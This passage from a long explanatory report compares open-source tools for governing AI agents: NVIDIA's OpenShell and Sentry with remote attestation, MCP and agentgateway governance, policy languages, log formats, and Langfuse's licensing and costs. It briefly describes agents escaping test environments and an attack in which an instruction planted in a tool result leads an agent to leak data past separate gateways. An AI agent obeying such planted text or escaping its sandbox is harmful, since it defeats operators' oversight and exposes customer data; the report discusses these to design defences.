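NVIDIA's summary, published with the launch post, lists five principles. Three of them are that policies should be verifiable, that enforcement should be "out-of-band" (outside the agent's own environment), and that the platform should control the path to the model. The prover implements the first, and Sentry implements the other two.

The other two principles depend more on people outside NVIDIA. One scales an agent's authority with the visibility of its reasoning, so an agent would presumably get wider permissions if the operator can inspect its reasoning. Model developers decide how much of that reasoning their customers see, and the reasoning a model writes may not reflect why it acted. The last principle divides responsibility among AI labs, the businesses that use agents, and hardware providers.

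That division doesn't settle who pays when $4,000 goes to the wrong customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's platform as an example of technical controls that are maturing faster than the law. Such controls can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so.

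### Which parts are open

NVIDIA calls OpenShell open source, but it describes the platform as an "open reference system design" and Sentry as a "security software framework". A reference design is a published plan that other companies can follow to combine components. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) describes both OpenShell and Sentry as open source, but OpenShell's licence may not cover Sentry.

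Sentry contains some open-source software. NVIDIA built DOCA Tower on Envoy, a widely used program for routing network traffic. Envoy's permissive licence allows NVIDIA to keep its additions private, so an auditor may be able to read Envoy's code but not what NVIDIA added.

In October NVIDIA announced a larger design, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which assigns an NVIDIA product to each job. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". Rubin is the system that runs AI models, and Vera is the general-purpose processor that runs the agent's program.

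| Part | How open it is | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Source code under Apache 2.0 | Many makers' machines, including extensions to Arm and Intel platforms |
| Sentry | Contains open-source components | NVIDIA BlueField-4 |
| Open Agent Safety Platform | Published design | OpenShell's hardware, plus BlueField-4 for those who want Sentry |
| OpenShell Reference Architecture | Published design | NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, Vera and BlueField |

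*NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Sentry as an optional layer. The retailer could therefore use OpenShell on its existing servers without buying anything from NVIDIA.

### From published code to a running machine

Publishing OpenShell's code lets anyone search it for flaws and check that the supervisor works as NVIDIA describes. It doesn't prove how a particular server behaves, because someone has to compile the code, package it, install it and write the policy, and can change the code along the way. The retailer could show a regulator the official version while running a copy whose supervisor lets every refund through.

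NVIDIA's documentation explains how to verify the contents of OpenShell's images, the packages that users install. This helps the retailer confirm that its copy is genuine, but the regulator still has to trust the retailer's claim that it is running that copy. Remote attestation is meant to replace that claim with a cryptographic proof, in three steps.

The machine first measures its software. As it starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and a protected chip combines the hashes into one value:

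*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*s*ᵢ))

Here *s*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of software, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and *m*ᵢ is the running result. Each result depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any character in any piece changes the final value. The pieces can include both OpenShell and the retailer's policy file.

The auditor then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final value, using a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The random number stops the retailer from resending an old proof.

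Finally, the auditor uses a certificate from the chip's maker to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then checks the signed value against the one that the approved software and policy should produce. If the software is open source, the auditor can compile it and calculate the expected value independently, as long as the same code always compiles to identical files. With closed software, the auditor has to ask the vendor for the expected value.

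An outside auditor could then confirm that a given machine started with the official OpenShell and a policy that allows refunds only through the gateway. The proof would not show whether the policy was sensible, whether anyone had exploited a flaw after the machine started, or whether a second refund agent was running on another server without OpenShell. To rule out a second agent, the auditor needs a way to tie payments to attested machines, such as a payment company that accepts refunds only from those machines.

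The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker. The maker could certify a fake chip or lose control of its keys, and a design flaw could let an attacker extract a key from a real chip and sign false measurements with it. The auditor can't rule out any of these by reading OpenShell's code. If the chip is NVIDIA's, one company wrote the runtime and the monitor and built the hardware that signs their measurements. An auditor could reduce this dependence on one company by asking for a second proof from another maker's chip in the same server.

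NVIDIA advertises some parts of this process. An AI-generated summary at the top of its Sentry post mentions "attested telemetry" and tamper-evident records stored on the BlueField-4, which suggests that a recipient could check where the monitoring data came from. Sentry's check of program hashes resembles the measuring and comparing steps, but it serves whoever operates Sentry. Neither feature lets an outside auditor demand proof of the OpenShell version and policy on a retailer's server. A regulator who wants that proof should request it explicitly rather than assume that "attested" telemetry includes it.

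### Who has adopted it

According to Mascellino, more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow. "Working with" can mean anything from an endorsement to a finished product, so the adopters' own accounts are more useful.

Red Hat says it is integrating OpenShell with its AI platform so that customers can bring any agent and run it under the platform's security policies. This could spread OpenShell to companies that would not download it themselves, and it gives another large software company a reason to understand the code. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, was also integrating OpenShell, and that Microsoft was working with NVIDIA to bring it to Windows.

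Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, its workplace chat service. When an agent asks for an additional permission, a person can approve or reject the request there. The retailer's supervisor could use this to decide whether the refund agent may contact a new server. The refund gateway would still have to handle approval of a particular $4,000 payment.

These integrations show that other companies consider OpenShell worth building on, but not how many agents run inside it or how well it withstands attack. In March, Ashley said businesses still lacked two kinds of proof: independent security audits and working installations in regulated industries. Agent Security Index plans to run laboratory tests, but by early November it had not tested OpenShell or any other tool it lists.

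### A common safety layer or a way to sell hardware

There is a good case that NVIDIA is building OpenShell for everyone, since it runs competitors' agents and doesn't need NVIDIA's processors. Ashley compares it to Linux and Kubernetes, the standard open-source system for managing software across many servers. Both became common foundations because rivals could adopt them without negotiating a contract. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also argues that openness helps safety because many defenders can inspect, test and improve open tools.

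NVIDIA also has a commercial motive. Free software can raise demand for the hardware it runs on, and NVIDIA can sell more processors if businesses feel comfortable running thousands of agents. The same logic connects Microsoft's toolkit to Agent 365. Agents need a lot of ordinary computing power because they run tools and scripts between calls to the model, and NVIDIA now sells a processor, Vera, for that work. In an October post on the reference architecture, NVIDIA (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading conventional processor, and completed agents' work cycles 1.8 times as fast. A rack of Vera processors can hold more than 11,000 agent environments at once.

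That interest also affects how NVIDIA describes the problem. The escapes from test environments had started a debate about the pace of agent development, and NVIDIA responded in its launch post that safety research should speed up. This may well be right, but NVIDIA sells the computers that agents run on, so it would be unlikely to recommend fewer agents.

The first account fits OpenShell and the second fits Sentry. A retailer that uses only OpenShell can switch to another company's servers and keep its policies, but one that depends on Sentry loses its hardware monitor if it stops using BlueField-4 chips. NVIDIA builds that chip into every Vera Rubin computing and storage system, so Sentry gives both existing customers and everyone else a reason to choose NVIDIA's hardware.

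Where NVIDIA puts new features will show which account fits the project. If drift detection and attestation remain exclusive to Sentry, OpenShell could become the basic edition of a hardware product. If another chip maker builds its own monitor from the published design, and OpenShell works equally well with it, the claim that OpenShell is a common layer becomes much stronger.

NVIDIA controls what enters each OpenShell release because the official code is in its own repository. Version 0.1.7, released on 3 November, switched the log to a newer edition of OCSF and broke compatibility with systems that read older ones. The change may have been sensible, but users had to adapt to it or stay on the old version. Tech Wire Asia (2026) lists the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared open-source projects, among the first partners in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, but membership doesn't give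 the foundation any say over OpenShell's releases.

Ashley thinks NVIDIA's position could be powerful, because a company that controls the standard runtime also controls the boundary around agents that use its competitors' models. The licence limits that power, because Red Hat or a group of cloud companies could fork the code if NVIDIA neglected OpenShell or steered it too far towards its own hardware. They would still have to buy the hardware monitor from NVIDIA or build another.

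## The Model Context Protocol and agentgateway: open specifications under a foundation

The retailer can replace its refund gateway without rebuilding its agents if the agents and the new gateway use the same format for tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supplies that format. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP in late 2024 and a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which Anthropic's competitors also fund. AAIF also hosts agentgateway, an open-source gateway built by the networking company Solo.io. Microsoft and NVIDIA control the projects they publish, so comparing those projects with MCP and agentgateway could show how much more independence a foundation provides.

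### One refund in MCP's format

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent product that connects to it. The client starts by sending a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a description of each tool. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the retailer's refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
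  "description": "Refund a customer's order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "x-mcp-header": "Amount" }
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide when the tool is relevant, and the schema defines the arguments it has to supply. To refund $4,000, the client sends a `tools/call` request. With the sender's details and the routine opening lines left out, it would look like this:

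```
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Param-Amount: 400000

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "12345", "amount_cents": 400000}}}
```

A gateway can stand between the two because it acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the payment system. The tool's name and the amount are in the same places whether the agent comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or the retailer's own engineers. The retailer could therefore switch to another company's model and keep its $500 rule without help from either model developer. The gateway can also shorten the tool list, because MCP allows the list to depend on the caller's permissions. An agent that only answers product questions wouldn't receive the refund tool.

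The lines above the blank one are HTTP headers, which network equipment can read without opening the message body. Before the specification's July release, the project behind it, also called Model Context Protocol (2026), explained that gateways had needed "deep packet inspection" to find out what a call was for. Since that release, every call sent over the web must carry its method and tool name in the headers. The header with the amount is optional, and the server requests it through the `x-mcp-header` line in the tool's description. That header could help a product such as OpenShell, whose rules cover headers but not bodies. But a compromised client could write $450 in the header and $4,000 in the body, so some part of the system has to compare the two before any money moves.

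The July release also removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained. This makes a gateway easier to run on many machines, but MCP no longer supplies a session ID that would link eight refunds of $499, so the gateway has to keep its own running total for each user or order. The gateway should take the user's identity from a login token, because the client writes its own name into the request.

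MCP now has a standard way for a server to ask for confirmation during a call. The server returns the result `input_required`, and the client collects an answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to check with the user before a query deletes data. The mechanism suits a person supervising their own agent. For the retailer's $4,000 refund, it provides only weak evidence that the supervisor approved, because the answer arrives through the agent's software. Zhao's objection to approvals recorded by the agent therefore also applies. The supervisor should send the approval to the gateway by a separate route.

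The specification also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a product can conform to MCP without ever asking for approval. It does require servers to check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients must not trust a server's notes about how a tool behaves unless they trust the server itself. A gateway that waived approval for any tool labelled harmless would be relying on whoever wrote the label to have described the tool accurately.

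### Eighty connectors or eighteen

Without a common format, someone has to write a separate connector for each pair of agent product and gateway. For *n* agent products and *m* gateways, the comparison is

*n* × *m* connectors without a common interface, *n* + *m* implementations with one

Connecting 8 agent products to 10 gateways requires up to 80 separate connectors, or 18 implementations of a shared protocol. A ninth agent product would need up to 10 more connectors, or one more implementation.

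Eighty is an upper limit, since companies probably would not have connected every agent to every gateway. Gateway makers would have supported only the most popular agents, and a new gateway would have started with few agents it could govern, so the common format helps newcomers most.

The Model Context Protocol is widely used. The project reported in July that its main software kits were getting nearly half a billion downloads a month. That figure includes automated downloads, but AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all backed the July release, and ChatGPT and Claude both support the protocol.

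The 18 implementations still need maintenance. The July release broke compatibility with older software, especially programs that relied on sessions. It also introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

### How agentgateway reached the foundation

Solo.io started agentgateway in March 2025. The company's engineers had long experience with Envoy, the network proxy that NVIDIA later used in Sentry, and considered building on it. They wrote a new program instead because they concluded that Envoy would need major changes to handle agents' protocols (Sun, 2025, *Solo.io Contributes agentgateway to Linux Foundation*).

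One of those protocols is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open specification for messages between agents. The retailer's refund agent might use it to ask a delivery company's agent whether a sofa was damaged on the way. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Agentgateway handles A2A, MCP, requests to AI models and ordinary web traffic, so one set of rules can cover all four. Administrators can decide which tools each client may use. The software is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Use agentgateway to Mediate MCP and LLM Traffic at Solo.io* (Sun, 2026) describes how Solo.io runs it for its own agents without modifying them or their tools.

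The Linux Foundation accepted agentgateway on 25 August 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025) promised "neutral governance" and said the project would remain independent of any vendor. Solo.io then looked for a foundation dedicated to agents and applied to AAIF on 8 April 2026. AAIF's Technical Committee approved the project on 13 May, and its Governing Board did so on 21 May. AAIF announced the move on 4 June.

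*Designing agentgateway* (Sun, 2026) reports that weekly downloads rose from about 100,000 in February to more than a million by June. As with Microsoft's toolkit, downloads don't show how many agents run behind the gateway. Accounts from users are more informative. An engineer at the data company NIQ, quoted in *Happy 1st birthday, agentgateway!* (Sun, 2026), described using agentgateway as the central point for enforcing policies on MCP traffic, including access to individual tools. Istio, a widely used open-source system for managing traffic between programs, has adopted agentgateway as an option for AI traffic.

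### What members pay for

The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025, according to the press release in Fierce Network's *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists the eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By May 2026 AAIF had 190 members.

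AAIF publishes its fees and what each level receives:

| Level | Fee for a company already in the Linux Foundation | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, none available) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat and direct input on new projects and policy |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominations for an elected board seat that Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Nominations for committees and a place in working groups |
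| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Participation without a vote |

At these prices, the Platinum fees alone total $2.8 million. Platinum members also influence which projects enter, because each has one representative on the Technical Committee that reviews applications. David Nalley of AWS, the board's chair, describes this arrangement in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) and adds that anyone may watch the committee's meetings.

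The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a public web standards mailing list that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that other standards bodies charge similar fees, which mostly pay for administrative staff. Both can be right, since a foundation needs paid staff and the companies that pay most get the seats. That is a drawback for anyone who wants independent checkpoints, because several of those companies also sell agents, models or competing gateways. Consumer groups and regulators have no comparable place on the board.

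### Who decides what MCP requires

MCP's own maintainers decide what goes into the specification, and paying foundation membership fees doesn't give a company a vote. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, so if the AWS engineer among them leaves, AWS can't send a replacement. The project chose this arrangement to prevent "capture by any single organization", according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced it.

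Two Lead Maintainers have final authority over the Model Context Protocol. Under its published governance rules, they can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers who steer the specification. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules, but two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the Linux Foundation entity that legally houses the project must approve the changes.

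Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-invented MCP, and Den Delimarsky joined him in the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Soria Parra also chairs AAIF's Technical Committee, according to agentgateway (2026). The Core Maintainers include engineers from AWS and OpenAI, but they can't overrule a Lead Maintainer's veto. Two employees of a company that sells agents would therefore make the final decision on any proposal to require that every agent product let a person refuse a tool call.

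So far, competitors have been able to shape MCP. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed an extension for interactive displays, and AWS contributed one for long-running tasks. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and license it under Apache 2.0, so the licence can't be changed in the way Riehle describes.

Anyone may fork MCP, but a fork of a specification is much harder to establish than a fork of a program. If Solo.io managed agentgateway badly, another company could copy it, and the copy would work with existing agents immediately because it would use the same interface. A rival version of MCP would be useful only once makers of agents, gateways and tools had adopted it.

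### The record of who contributes

Agentgateway's supporters point to the number and variety of its contributors. Sun counted 179 active contributors in March 2026. In June, the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* put the figure at more than 300, from over 60 organisations. The project page, the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway*, lists 1,145 total contributors and 317 organisations.

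These last totals probably include people who worked on older code that the project absorbed, because the same page dates the first contribution to December 2018, more than six years before Solo.io started the project. The Linux Foundation also counts anyone who reports a problem as an active contributor, the same as someone who writes code.

A better test is how much of the work depends on a few companies. Boysel (2026), in *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, applies one to 116 open-source agent projects. The method ranks organisations by their share of contributions, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and finds the smallest number, *k*, that together account for at least half. The risk score is

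*R* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*

If one company makes 80% of the contributions, *k* is 1 and the score is 0.8. If four companies each make 15% of the contributions and many small contributors make the rest, *k* is 4 and the score is 0.6 / 4, or 0.15.

Boysel finds that many of the projects depend on a few organisations. One organisation dominates LiteLLM, a popular gateway for model traffic, while contributions to MCP are spread more widely. Boysel works for the Linux Foundation and recommends that projects consider joining a foundation such as AAIF. The data can't show that foundations cause the wider spread, since projects that already have many contributors may be more likely to join one. The measure also doesn't capture who controls a project's decisions. Many companies contribute to the MCP specification, but two Anthropic employees can veto any change.

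The report gives no score for agentgateway, and the project's headcounts can't replace one. Solo.io clearly still leads the project in public. Its head of open source, Lin Sun, wrote both the anniversary post and the design explanation on AAIF's blog, which sets out what "we" plan for the next twelve months. That is normal for a project less than two years old, and companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat also contribute. The evidence supports the claim that agentgateway is open to other companies and that its licence protects them if they disagree with Solo.io, but not the claim that the project is neutral.

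AAIF's other gateway, Agent Router (formerly Envoy AI Gateway), joined in September 2026 and offers stronger evidence of shared control than agentgateway. Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) reports that Bloomberg, Nutanix, AMD, Tetrate and Netflix share its nine maintainer seats, with none holding a majority. It had only 132 contributors from 21 organisations, far fewer than the number claimed for agentgateway, but a retailer worried about one vendor taking over should give more weight to the maintainer seats than to contributor numbers. The retailer also benefits from the foundation having two gateways, because both work with MCP and it can move between them.

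### Rules that don't carry over

MCP standardises the request but not the rule that decides whether to allow it. AWS uses Cedar, Microsoft's toolkit accepts Cedar and Rego, and agentgateway uses the Common Expression Language (CEL). With simplified field names, the retailer's $500 limit would look like this in each:

```
Cedar   permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
        when { context.input.amount_cents <= 50000 };

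Rego    allow if {
          input.tool == "issue_refund"
          input.arguments.amount_cents <= 50000
        }

CEL     tool.name == "issue_refund" && tool.arguments.amount_cents <= 50000
```

Translating the condition is easy, but the languages differ in what happens when it doesn't hold. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. The Rego rule above returns no answer for a $4,000 refund unless its author adds a default, so the outcome depends on how the gateway handles a missing answer. The CEL line is a true-or-false test, and the gateway's settings determine whether "true" permits or blocks the call. An engineer could therefore copy the conditions correctly and still have a gateway that lets the refund through.

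Suppose each agent's custom connector takes an engineer ten days, and rewriting and testing each rule takes half a day. A retailer with eight agents and 60 rules would spend 80 days on connectors and 30 on rules if it changed gateways. MCP removes most of the connector work but none of the rule work. As the retailer adds rules, the work of rewriting them becomes the main reason to stay with its current gateway, even if that gateway is fully open source.

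Translation software can reduce this work. In September 2026, Solo.io announced agentdesktop, a tool that converts central policies into the settings formats of products such as Claude Code and Codex. *Solo.io Pushes Agentic AI Governance to the Desktop with Open-Source agentdesktop* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) noted that the code was not yet public. A converter can only produce rules that the target product supports, so it might turn a rule that holds a refund for approval into one that refuses the refund, or drop the rule entirely.

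A more ambitious answer is to standardise the controls themselves. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, the argument is that finding tools is the easy part and authorisation is the hard part. Their proposed protocol labels each tool with a risk level and the permissions it needs. By default, an action that changes data becomes a draft for a person to review. For risky actions, the gateway ties execution to a hash, as in Podala Narasimha's design, but this one also covers the action's calculated effect:

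*h* = H(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*)))

Here *t* is the tool, *x* its arguments, *I* the calculated effect, *C* a fixed way of writing all three down, and *H* the hash function. An optional second hash covers the current state of the order. If another agent refunds order 12345 while the request is waiting for the supervisor, the state changes, and the gateway refuses the refund even if the supervisor then approves it, which prevents a second payment.

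This would solve a problem that MCP leaves to each gateway. For now it is a proposal from a company, Accentrust, and several university researchers. Agent makers and gateway makers would have to adopt it before it made switching easier. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway.

Government standards could give buyers requirements to ask for. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards, including security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they would affect gateways mainly through contracts and laws that refer to them.

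### Two gateways and two sets of records

An agent's model requests and tool calls may pass through separate gateways, often from different vendors. Stacklok's *The two-door problem* argues that attacks can evade both. In its example, a tool's result contains a planted instruction but looks normal to the tool gateway. The agent then leaks data in a model request that looks normal to the model gateway.

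Stacklok sells a product that covers both model requests and tool calls, and the attack in its example is less common than it suggests. A request to a model normally goes to the model's provider, so attackers get the data only if they have some control over the account or address that receives it. The database leak by email that worries Kaptein and colleagues involves only tool calls, so a tool gateway that tracks history could catch it on its own. The more general problem is that if the two gateways identify the agent differently, an investigator may struggle to connect the planted instruction to the refund that followed. Agentgateway avoids this by handling both kinds of traffic, but it makes the retailer more dependent on one program.

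Shared log formats would let the retailer keep separate gateways and still combine their records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises records of what software does, is writing conventions for AI systems, with common names for details such as the model's provider, the tool called and the amount of text processed. The MCP specification marks the protocol's logging feature as outdated and lists OpenTelemetry as one of the replacements.

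The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Their status was still "Development", which means names can change. Greptime (2026) lists one such change, from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends that existing tools keep their current names by default to avoid breaking users' systems. Two gateways can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same detail, and a search for the new name would miss records that use the old one.

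Security products add further formats. If a retailer ran its agent in OpenShell behind agentgateway, it would get the sandbox's decisions in OCSF, a security format, and could get the gateway's records in OpenTelemetry format. To trace one refund through both, it would need an identifier that appears in each. Until the formats settle, it would be sensible to store the original MCP request with each decision, after removing passwords and unneeded customer data, because a replacement gateway will be able to read that request even if its own log uses different field names.

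## Langfuse: self-hosted records and the features that cost money

A retailer that stores the original request with every decision can use Langfuse, an open-source program, to keep and search those records. Three founders started the company behind Langfuse in 2023, and ClickHouse, which makes the database Langfuse runs on, bought the company in January 2026. Anyone may run the main program for free, but several functions that control access to the records need a paid licence.

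### What it records

Langfuse calls the record of one complete interaction a trace. Each step inside it, such as a model call or a tool call, is an observation. A score is an evaluation that a person, a fixed test or another AI model attaches afterwards. The $4,000 refund might look like this:

```
Trace: complaint about order 12345
  Model call   asks for the order details
  Tool call    get_order, order 12345
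  Model call   asks for a refund of $4,000
  Tool call    issue_refund, held for approval
  Score        followed refund policy: yes
```

Langfuse also stores how long each step took and what each model call cost. The refund gateway still controls whether the refund may go ahead, not Langfuse. Langfuse can alert a supervisor that costs have jumped, but only after the agent has acted.

Developers usually send data to Langfuse by adding its library to the agent's program. Software that supports OpenTelemetry can also send data, and agentgateway's *Langfuse* explains how to connect that gateway. The library has the weakness Dai and colleagues exposed, because the agent's own program writes the record. A gateway's logs avoid this weakness, but Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* points out that they don't show why the agent made a request, so a retailer should collect both kinds of record. The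 retailer should also make sure that the agent's Langfuse key can't delete anything. Administrators have been able to limit each key's permissions since October 2026.

To host Langfuse, an organisation runs two applications and four storage systems: a Postgres database, a ClickHouse database, a Redis cache and a file store. A developer can start them all on a laptop with a few commands. Langfuse says that its online service, Langfuse Cloud, uses the same code, and that a self-hosted copy can run without an internet connection.

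### How many organisations use it

The published figures come from interested parties. Langfuse's founders gave some in *Doubling Down on Open Source* (Klingen, Rawert and Deichmann, 2025), and ClickHouse (2026) gave others when it announced its purchase of Langfuse. Another source, *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), is by Orrick, the law firm that represented Langfuse in the sale. The newest figures are on Langfuse's adoption page.

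| Date | Library installs per month | Container downloads, all time | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (founders) | Over 7 million | Over 5.5 million | Over 8,000 self-hosted copies active each month |
| 16 January 2026 (ClickHouse) | Over 23.1 million | Over 6 million | 63 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies |
| 26 January 2026 (Orrick) | Over 26 million | Over 6 million | Over 2,000 paying customers |
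| Late November 2026 (Langfuse) | Over 65 million | Over 38 million | 129 of the Fortune 500 |

Use has clearly grown, but the table overstates some of the growth. The November total for container downloads (packaged copies of the server program) combines two sites, while the January total may cover only one of them. The library install counts include automated installs. Langfuse warns that the figures for LangSmith, a competitor, are skewed because every installation of the LangChain framework also downloads LangSmith. But Langfuse's page lists AutoGPT, Dify and LlamaIndex among the projects that depend on its library, so some of its installs may also come from people installing other software.

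A count of large companies could give one team's trial the same weight as a company-wide system. Paying customers are better evidence of commitment, but a customer may pay only $29 a month. The most useful figure for self-hosting is the 8,000 active copies, though it dates from June 2025 and probably misses copies whose owners switched off usage reports. None of these numbers shows whether anybody uses the records for oversight, because a developer trying to speed up a slow agent counts the same as an auditor.

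### Where the free edition stops

Langfuse separates free from paid code by folder. Everything outside the folders named "ee" has the permissive MIT licence. The code inside them is also public, so an auditor can read it, but it needs a paid key to run. In June 2025 the founders moved evaluations, human labelling and several other functions to the MIT licence and kept security and administration functions commercial. According to Langfuse's *License keys* and the company's guide to securing a self-hosted copy, the division is now as follows:

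| Function | Free self-hosted edition | With a paid key |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, costs, evaluations and alerts | Included | Included |
| Single sign-on (one company login for all software) | Included, and administrators can make it compulsory | Included |
| Access control | Roles across a whole organisation | Also separate roles for each project |
| Log of changes people make in Langfuse | Stored in the database, with no viewer | Viewer and export |
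| Log of who read which records | None | Available, but off by default |
| Data retention | Keeps everything until someone deletes it | Can delete data automatically after a set number of days |

Single sign-on is cheaper for self-hosters than for Cloud customers, who need an add-on or the Enterprise plan to connect a company login system.

Respan, which sells a competing product, objects that several vendors "publish source while gating the compliance features that make self-hosting worthwhile". This is partly true of Langfuse. Its audit log, a paid feature, records what people and API keys do inside Langfuse, such as deleting a trace or changing a score. The agent's own actions are recorded in the traces, which are free. An investigator can therefore reconstruct the $4,000 refund without a paid license, as long as the trace is complete and nobody has deleted it.

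The free edition is less useful for supervising the people who keep the records. An engineer can search the log of changes with a database query, but a compliance officer who can't write queries has to ask that engineer, who may be the person under investigation. The retailer also can't find out who read the customer's complaint, because the free edition doesn't record reads. Langfuse's *Audit Logs* says the paid version records each covered read before returning any data and refuses the read if it can't record it. Buying a license key after a leak doesn't recover records of earlier reads.

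Separate roles for each project would let the retailer block the refund team from the refund records while still letting it work on other projects. A free user could get a similar result by giving the refund agent its own organisation within Langfuse, but would have to manage two sets of accounts. Retention limits matter less to an investigator, who benefits if the free edition keeps everything. The paid feature described in Langfuse's *Data Retention* mainly helps with privacy rules that require deletion, and a competent engineer could write a substitute.

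Bifrost, an open-core gateway for models and tools, reserves controls that are closer to the agents for its enterprise edition. The release notes for that edition include approvals of apps and MCP servers for particular teams or users, and a kill switch that can also be limited in scope. A company that uses only the free gateway would need another way to do these jobs. The objection is therefore stronger for Bifrost than for Langfuse, whose paid features mostly control access to records.

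### Why these functions cost money

Langfuse replies that its commercial licences fund the free code. The economics of open core explain why a vendor would choose these functions to charge for. If *N* organisations run the free edition, a share *s* of them buy a licence, and each pays *L* a year, the vendor earns

*s* × *N* × *L*

If 1% of 8,000 organisations pay $30,000 each, the vendor earns $2.4 million, enough to pay 16 engineers $150,000 each. Making a feature free benefits the vendor if it attracts many new users and few customers were paying for it. The founders thought evaluations met both conditions, because competitors already offered them and developers expected them. A log of who read which records attracts few developers, but a bank's compliance department may insist on it. If making the log free led half the buyers to cancel, Langfuse would need twice as many users to earn the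 same income.

This is a good reason to charge large companies for something, but a company's size is a poor guide to how much oversight its agents need. A ten-person firm whose agent can move clients' money has more use for a read log than a large publisher whose agent suggests headlines. Langfuse could reduce the problem by recording reads for everyone and charging only for the viewer, as it already does with changes.

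### When self-hosting is cheaper

Self-hosting has a fixed monthly cost *F*, mostly staff time, and a smaller cost *c* for each unit of data. An online service charges a price *p* per unit. Self-hosting is cheaper above

*n* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

A Langfuse billing unit is normally one trace, observation or score. Each paid plan includes the first 100,000 units a month, according to Langfuse's *Pricing*. Further units cost $8 per 100,000 up to 1 million, $7 up to 10 million, $6.50 up to 50 million and $6 after that. The Pro plan also has a base fee of $199 a month, according to Toolradar's *Langfuse Pricing 2026* (2026).

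The costs of self-hosting have to be assumptions. Suppose an engineer costs $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month, and spends a fifth of the time on Langfuse. With $500 for basic servers, *F* is $3,000 a month. Extra storage and computing might cost $1 per 100,000 units. At an average price of $7, the formula gives

3,000 / (7 − 1) = 500 blocks of 100,000, or 50 million units a month

The full price list gives almost the same answer: at 50 million units, the Pro plan costs $3,501 and self-hosting costs $3,500. The result depends heavily on staff time:

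| Share of one engineer's time | Fixed cost per month | Self-hosting is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,750 | 27 million units |
| 20% | $3,000 | 50 million units |
| 50% | $6,750 | 125 million units |

If each complaint produces one trace, ten observations and one score, a retailer with 100,000 complaints a month generates 1.2 million units, which would cost about $285 on the Pro plan or about $3,010 if the retailer hosted Langfuse itself. The Pro plan is probably cheaper for most other users too. Langfuse's adoption page reports more than 110 billion observations a month and more than 50,000 companies, an average of around 2.2 million observations a month per company if both figures cover the same users.

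Langfuse Cloud offers the log of changes only on its Enterprise plan, which Wyse's *Langfuse pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* (2026) listed at $2,499 a month in April. If the retailer wants that log but can manage with database queries and no log of reads, the free self-hosted edition becomes cheaper than Cloud at about 8.3 million units.

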